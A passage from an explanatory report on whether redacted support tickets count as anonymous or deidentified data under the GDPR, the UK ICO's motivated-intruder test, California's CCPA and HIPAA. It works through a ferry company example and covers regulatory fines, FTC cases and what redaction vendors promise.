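A supplier that uses the tickets to train its own product decides on its own purposes, so whether the tickets are personal data in its hands depends on its own means of identifying people. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends patient records without identifying details to an independent research institute and never gets them back. The supplier is in a similar position with the refund ticket, since hundreds of passengers could have written it. That would change if the supplier also ran the company's email system and could look up the sender. The captain's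 ticket is personal data in any case, because any supplier could probably identify the captain with a web search.

The ferry company is still sharing personal data, because it can identify both customers. It needs a legal basis for redacting the refund ticket and passing it on, even if the ticket is anonymous for the supplier.

Once the text is public, its possible readers include journalists and the customers' friends, colleagues and neighbours. Any of them could identify the captain. To identify the customer in the refund ticket, a reader would already need to know that this customer had complained about this ferry, and even then the ticket might fit many other passengers.

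### How likely is "reasonably likely"?

According to the Court, the risk of identification must be insignificant in reality but need not be zero. The Court has not set a numerical threshold. Krčo and colleagues note that low risk is defined separately for each setting. RAT-Bench uses a cut-off of 20%, which would be hard to call insignificant for a public dataset.

Some evidence supports companies that treat well-redacted text as anonymous. For more than 96% of the participants in the Anthropic interviews, web-search agents found no confirmed match. A recipient that obeys the law, holds no customer list and has little to gain from identifying anyone may have no realistic way to identify the author of an ordinary ticket.

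But a serious attempt at re-identification has become cheap, costing a few dollars or less per person in the tests described earlier. The EDPB expects agentic AI to reduce the time and cost further, particularly where the clues are spread across public sources. This weakens the argument that a search would take disproportionate effort.

Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for every person in it. Otherwise, the company has to treat the whole dataset as containing personal data unless it handles the risky records separately. The Anthropic interviews would fail this test because some participants could be identified.

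Large collections make this rule hard to meet. Suppose each redacted ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving its author identifiable, independently of the others. In a collection of 10,000 tickets, about ten authors would be identifiable, and the chance that none would be is about 1 in 22,000 (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰).

The EDPB does require an attack to be reasonably reliable to count as successful. In one of its examples, someone uses a dataset to estimate every employee's salary but gets only one right and cannot tell which, so the attack does not count as effective. An agent that can distinguish its strong matches from its weak ones, as the best models in the AgentDoxx tests could, is more of a problem.

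A high recall score doesn't show that redacted text is anonymous. A company would have to test whether the text could be used to single people out, link them to other records or infer information about them, and the EDPB expects it to document those tests. The EDPB also recommends repeating them periodically, because new technology and newly published information can make anonymous data personal again.

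Redaction is useful even if the text remains personal data. Article 25 of the GDPR names pseudonymisation as a measure for implementing data minimisation, the principle of using no more personal data than necessary, and Article 32 lists it as a possible security measure. If someone steals the ferry company's redacted tickets, most customers are better protected than if the thief had their names and email addresses. The company can claim these benefits, but the EDPB tells controllers not to use words such as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

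### The UK's motivated intruder

The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and neither *SRB* nor the EDPB's guidelines bind its courts. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, recommends testing anonymised data against a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who has no prior knowledge of the people in the data but wants to identify them. The test assumes that the intruder can search the web, consult public records and question people who may know more, but not that they have hacking skills or would commit crimes such as burglary.

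The test assumes that the intruder is motivated, so there is no need to argue about whether anyone would try to identify people. According to Krčo and colleagues, the ICO's 2025 guidance specifically requires organisations to consider the risk that large language models could be used to re-identify people. A company could therefore give a tester a sample of redacted tickets and an AI agent with web search, then see how many customers the tester can name.

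The standard intruder is a stranger, so the test can miss the risk from colleagues and relatives. Organisations have to consider separately what such people already know. The EDPB's broader list of possible attackers also includes cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies, but the EDPB does not expect every organisation to assess every attacker on it.

### Fines for failed anonymisation

European regulators have fined companies that described data as anonymous when it was not. In September 2024, the French regulator, the CNIL, fined the medical software company Cegedim Santé €800,000 for processing health data without authorisation. The company had passed patient records, which it considered anonymous, to clients for research. The records contained no names, but each patient of a given doctor had a unique identifier, so a recipient could follow that patient's history. The CNIL concluded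 that the data was only pseudonymised.

The Czech regulator fined the antivirus company Avast about €14 million in 2024 for passing on the browsing histories of around 100 million users to its subsidiary Jumpshot. Avast had told users the data was anonymised, but the regulator found that the histories were tied to unique identifiers and that at least some users could be re-identified.

Neither case involved names removed from free text, so neither shows how a regulator would judge a redacted support ticket. But replacing a customer's name with the same code in every ticket creates the same weakness.

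## Does redaction meet California's standard, and what do vendors promise?

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives the state's residents rights over their personal information, including the right to make a business delete it. Deidentified information is exempt, but removing identifying details isn't enough to qualify. The business must also make a public promise and contractually bind anyone who receives the data.

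The Act covers businesses above certain thresholds, such as those that buy, sell or share the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year. The examples below assume that the Act covers the ferry company and that Dana Whitlock lives in California.

### What "deidentified" means

The definition is in section 1798.140 of the state's Civil Code, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025) reprints. Information is deidentified only if nobody can reasonably link it to a particular consumer or use it to infer something about one. The business that holds it must also:

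1. take reasonable measures to prevent anyone from associating it with a consumer or household;
2. publicly commit to keeping it deidentified and not trying to re-identify it;
3. require every recipient, by contract, to follow all the same rules.

In the Act, "infer" covers assumptions as well as conclusions, but the inference has to concern a particular consumer. The ferry passenger's redacted refund request shows that somebody was annoyed about a late ferry, but it reveals nothing about a particular person unless a reader can work out who wrote it. The captain's message does not meet the standard, because a reader could identify Dana from a news report about the accident.

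The Act's definition of personal information excludes publicly available information, including information from widely distributed media. The company might argue that this exclusion applies because newspapers had already named the captain. But the newspapers didn't report that Dana had written letters that nobody answered, and the job description connects that complaint to Dana. Senate Bill 435 would narrow the exclusion, but a committee held the bill in August 2026.

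The Act sets no maximum risk of reidentification for deidentified information. The same section defines a "probabilistic identifier" as one that identifies a consumer with a certainty of "more probable than not", or above 50%, but it doesn't apply that threshold to deidentified information. A company would struggle to argue that a 40% chance of naming the right customer meets the standard.

Replacing names with codes does not by itself exempt data from the Act. The Act defines pseudonymisation much as the GDPR does, but exempts only deidentified information and aggregate information, which describes groups. A company can't call a set of redacted tickets aggregate information, because the definition excludes deidentified records of individuals.

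### The parts that software cannot supply

| Part of the definition | What a redactor contributes | What the business has to add |
|---|---|---|
| No reasonable way to link or infer | Removes the details it recognises | A check of what the remaining text reveals |
| Reasonable measures | Redaction | Limits on access, testing, a decision about the originals |
| Public commitment | Nothing | A published statement, for example in its privacy policy |
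| Contracts | Nothing | Terms with every recipient |

A company that removes every identifying detail from its tickets still doesn't have deidentified information under California's standard if it never published the required commitment. Tickets that plainly describe one person also fail the standard, whatever the company promises.

The contract condition is hard for public datasets to meet. If anyone can download a collection of redacted conversations without agreeing to terms, the publisher has no contract with them, so the collection seems unable to qualify however good the redaction is. Recipients who do sign must comply with the whole definition, which includes making their own public commitment and binding by contract anyone they pass the data to.

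California's approach comes from a 2012 report by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. As JD Supra quotes it, the report treats data as not reasonably linkable to a consumer if the company takes reasonable measures to de-identify it, publicly commits not to re-identify it, and has contracts that ban recipients from doing so. The measures must give the company a "reasonable level of justified confidence" that nobody can reasonably link the data to a consumer or device. European regulators give such contracts much less weight.

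The current conditions, which California voters approved in 2020, took effect in 2023. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2022), the earlier conditions dealt mostly with a company's internal arrangements, such as processes to prevent accidental release. Those are much harder for outsiders to check than a published promise.

The commitment not to re-identify has one exception, which lets a business try to re-identify its own data to check whether its process works. The ferry company could therefore run the UK's motivated intruder test on its own tickets. The exception mentions only the business, so a company that hires an outside tester would need to specify in the contract what the tester may do.

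### Deletion requests and other recent rules

Whether redaction meets the definition matters most when a customer asks a company to delete their data. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026, allow the company to comply by erasing, deidentifying or aggregating the data. It normally has 45 days to respond, or up to 90 if it explains the delay.

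If Dana asks the ferry company to delete the message, and the company runs Presidio over it, keeps the result and erases the original, it has not complied, because the text can still be linked to Dana. The same procedure might be enough for the refund request if the company also has the public commitment and the contracts.

A company can wait to delete information in a backup until it restores the backup or uses it commercially. Until then, someone with access to the backup could still match the redacted ticket to the original.

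Companies will soon have more records to erase or deidentify under California's deletion right. At present, they can keep information they obtained from someone other than the consumer, such as a data broker. Governor Newsom signed a law on 27 September 2026 that ends this exception from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026).

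The 2026 regulations also require a risk assessment before a business sells or shares personal information, or processes sensitive types of it. The business has to document its safeguards, and the regulations' examples include encryption, access controls and differential privacy, but not redaction. A business can still list redaction, but it would have to explain which harms the redaction reduces.

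### HIPAA's list

HIPAA, the health privacy law that covers hospitals and insurers, instead offers two ways to de-identify a patient's record, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI*. Under expert determination, a qualified expert uses statistical or scientific methods to conclude that the risk of identification is "very small", and documents the analysis. Under the safe harbour, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify the patient. Either way, HIPAA's privacy rule no longer restricts how the hospital uses or shares the record.

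A fixed list suits pattern matching because a programmer can turn it into code almost line by line, without estimating how likely anyone is to identify the patient.

| Identifiers on the list | Kinds | How a redactor can find them |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, fax and Social Security numbers; email, web and IP addresses | 6 | Patterns |
| Dates more specific than a year | 1 | Patterns and the name tagger |
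| Names; places smaller than a state | 2 | Mostly the name tagger |
| Medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers; vehicle and device identifiers | 6 | Patterns, often a different one for each issuer |
| Biometric data such as fingerprints; full-face photographs | 2 | Not in ordinary text |
| Any other unique number, characteristic or code | 1 | No general method |

A simple list of details to remove can give a lot of protection, as the rule on dates shows. Golle estimates that 63.3% of Americans are unique by sex, ZIP code and full birth date, but only 0.2% are unique when the data gives only the year of birth.

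The list also covers identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members, according to JD Supra. Patterns have an advantage here over tools that protect only the main person in a text. A regex for phone numbers removes the patient's number and their sister's, because it matches any number in the right format. An employer's name is harder to catch, since it has no fixed format and the redactor may not be set to remove organisations.

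### What the list leaves in free text

Suppose Dana went to hospital after the accident, and a doctor wrote "captain of the ferry that ran aground, anxious, sleeping badly". The note contains no names, numbers or dates, so a pattern-based redactor would leave it unchanged. The last item on the list, any other unique characteristic, could cover Dana's job, but it has no set format that a programmer can code.

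The requirement of no actual knowledge is meant to deal with such details. The US Department of Health and Human Services explained it in its *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Escaping HIPAA* (2012), gives two situations from the guidance that apply to Dana. A hospital cannot use the safe harbour for a record that it knows contains a unique job, and knowing that a case has been in the news can also rule it out. A summary on the legal news site Mondaq mentions a patient who is the former president of a state university. According to the summary, whether a hospital must redact information in free text depends on whether that information gives the hospital actual knowledge of who the patient is.

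This puts the burden on people, because redaction software has no information about who commanded the ferry. It also gives hospitals an incentive not to read the output. A hospital that runs software over a million notes without checking the results may never learn that one of them describes a ferry captain. The doctor who wrote the note probably does know, so the hospital could not safely rely on ignorance, but staff preparing a large dataset are unlikely to ask every doctor.

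General awareness of the risk does not count as actual knowledge. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a hospital that knows of a study suggesting someone could re-identify the dataset. A hospital could therefore read about AI agents that identify people from their career details and still use the safe harbour. California's definition is stricter because it depends on what someone could reasonably do with the information rather than on what the business knows.

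Expert determination suits free text better because an expert can test what an attacker could learn from the remaining sentences, instead of only confirming that 18 kinds of identifier are gone. But both routes leave some risk, and an expert who assessed a dataset in 2012 could not have tested it against today's search agents.

California has separate rules for patient information de-identified under HIPAA. Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) reprints a section that bans businesses and other people from re-identifying this information, except for purposes such as treatment and payment. The section also requires contracts to sell or license the data to include certain terms. The ban deters companies that obey the law, but a colleague who reads the notes can still see the captain's job.

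### False claims of anonymity

A company can also get into trouble for what it tells its customers. In a non-binding blog post, *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), FTC staff wrote that the agency routinely compares companies' privacy claims with what they do. They described data as anonymous only "when it can never be associated back to a person". That is much stricter than the FTC's 2012 test or California's law, which both depend on what is reasonable. Hardly any detailed text about a real person could meet the staff's standard.

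The post is mainly about hashes, which Presidio can insert in place of real values. A computer can recover a hashed Social Security number, like a hashed IP address, by hashing every possible value until one matches. FTC staff estimate that this now takes seconds for Social Security numbers.

Several FTC cases followed this reasoning. In 2015 the agency alleged that Nomi, which tracked shoppers inside stores, had hashed their phones' identifiers but could still follow each phone over time. It also alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, had sent Facebook hashed email addresses while knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. Facebook could then learn who was seeking counselling. The fertility app Premom had promised to share only "non-identifiable data", but the agency alleged in 2023 that the app had shared advertising and device identifiers.

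The agency has continued to act on data that can identify someone. In May 2026 it finalised a settlement that lets the data broker Kochava sell or share sensitive location data only with the consumer's consent, and only to provide a service the consumer asked for. A writer in the Yale Journal on Regulation describes the data in that case as "essentially non-anonymized".

All these cases concern device identifiers, hashed contact details or location data. None shows how many names a redactor would have to miss, or how revealing a remaining job description would have to be, for it to be deceptive to call the text anonymous. The closest parallel is a redactor that replaces each customer's name with a permanent code, because the code works like the device identifiers in the Nomi case.

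### What the makers promise

Claims about redaction software fall into three kinds, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The tool helps with a duty | A thief who steals the logs finds fewer phone numbers | Recall for each type of identifier, measured on the customer's own text |
| The tool meets one duty | Copies of records leave out the numbers that a rule forbids | The share of whole documents with no misses, for every type the rule names |
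| The redacted data is exempt | A supplier can treat the tickets as deidentified | Attempts to re-identify people, plus whatever promises, contracts or expert findings the law requires |

OpenAI and Microsoft both make the first kind of claim. OpenAI warns users not to treat Privacy Filter as "an anonymization tool" or "a compliance certification", and describes it as one part of a larger system. It advises human review for legal, medical and financial text. Microsoft warns that Presidio may not find all sensitive information.

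Microsoft's documentation for its Azure service in China goes further, describing Azure's detector as safeguarding sensitive data "to ensure full compliance with privacy regulations". No detector can ensure that, because privacy regulations impose many duties unrelated to finding names in text. California's rules, for example, require a business to confirm that it has received a deletion request within 10 business days and to pass the request on to its service providers.

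Even if Microsoft means only that the redacted text is exempt, the evidence is against it. In RAT-Bench's plain conversations, 22% of people were still re-identifiable after Azure's redaction, although the benchmark chose people with rare combinations of facts. The same Azure page defines PII to include any "combination of data" that identifies someone, but the service sorts details into predefined types. A detector that finds each type separately doesn't assess what the remaining facts reveal together.

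The second kind of claim can be reasonable when a rule lists specific identifiers. If a Californian asks a business for a copy of their personal information, the business must leave out Social Security numbers, driving licence numbers, financial account numbers, passwords and a few other items. It must still tell the person which of these it holds and give them a way to confirm that the values are correct. Presidio's default output, which replaces the number with a label such as `<US_SSN>`, comes close to what the rule requires. The business doesn't need to hide the person's identity, so quasi-identifiers and job descriptions don't matter.

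Recall still has to be high. Suppose a business answers 1,000 such requests, each copy contains two of these items, and the redactor has an independent 99% chance of catching each one. About 20 copies would contain something the business had to withhold. The redactor would probably miss a larger share of passwords, since they have no standard format.

A claim that redacted data is exempt needs the most evidence, and a vendor can supply only some of it. The vendor could publish re-identification tests on text like the customer's, but it can't know what the customer's suppliers could look up, or sign the customer's contracts. If a ferry company tells passengers their messages are "anonymised" because a vendor used the word, the company is making that claim too, and the FTC could compare it with what the company does.
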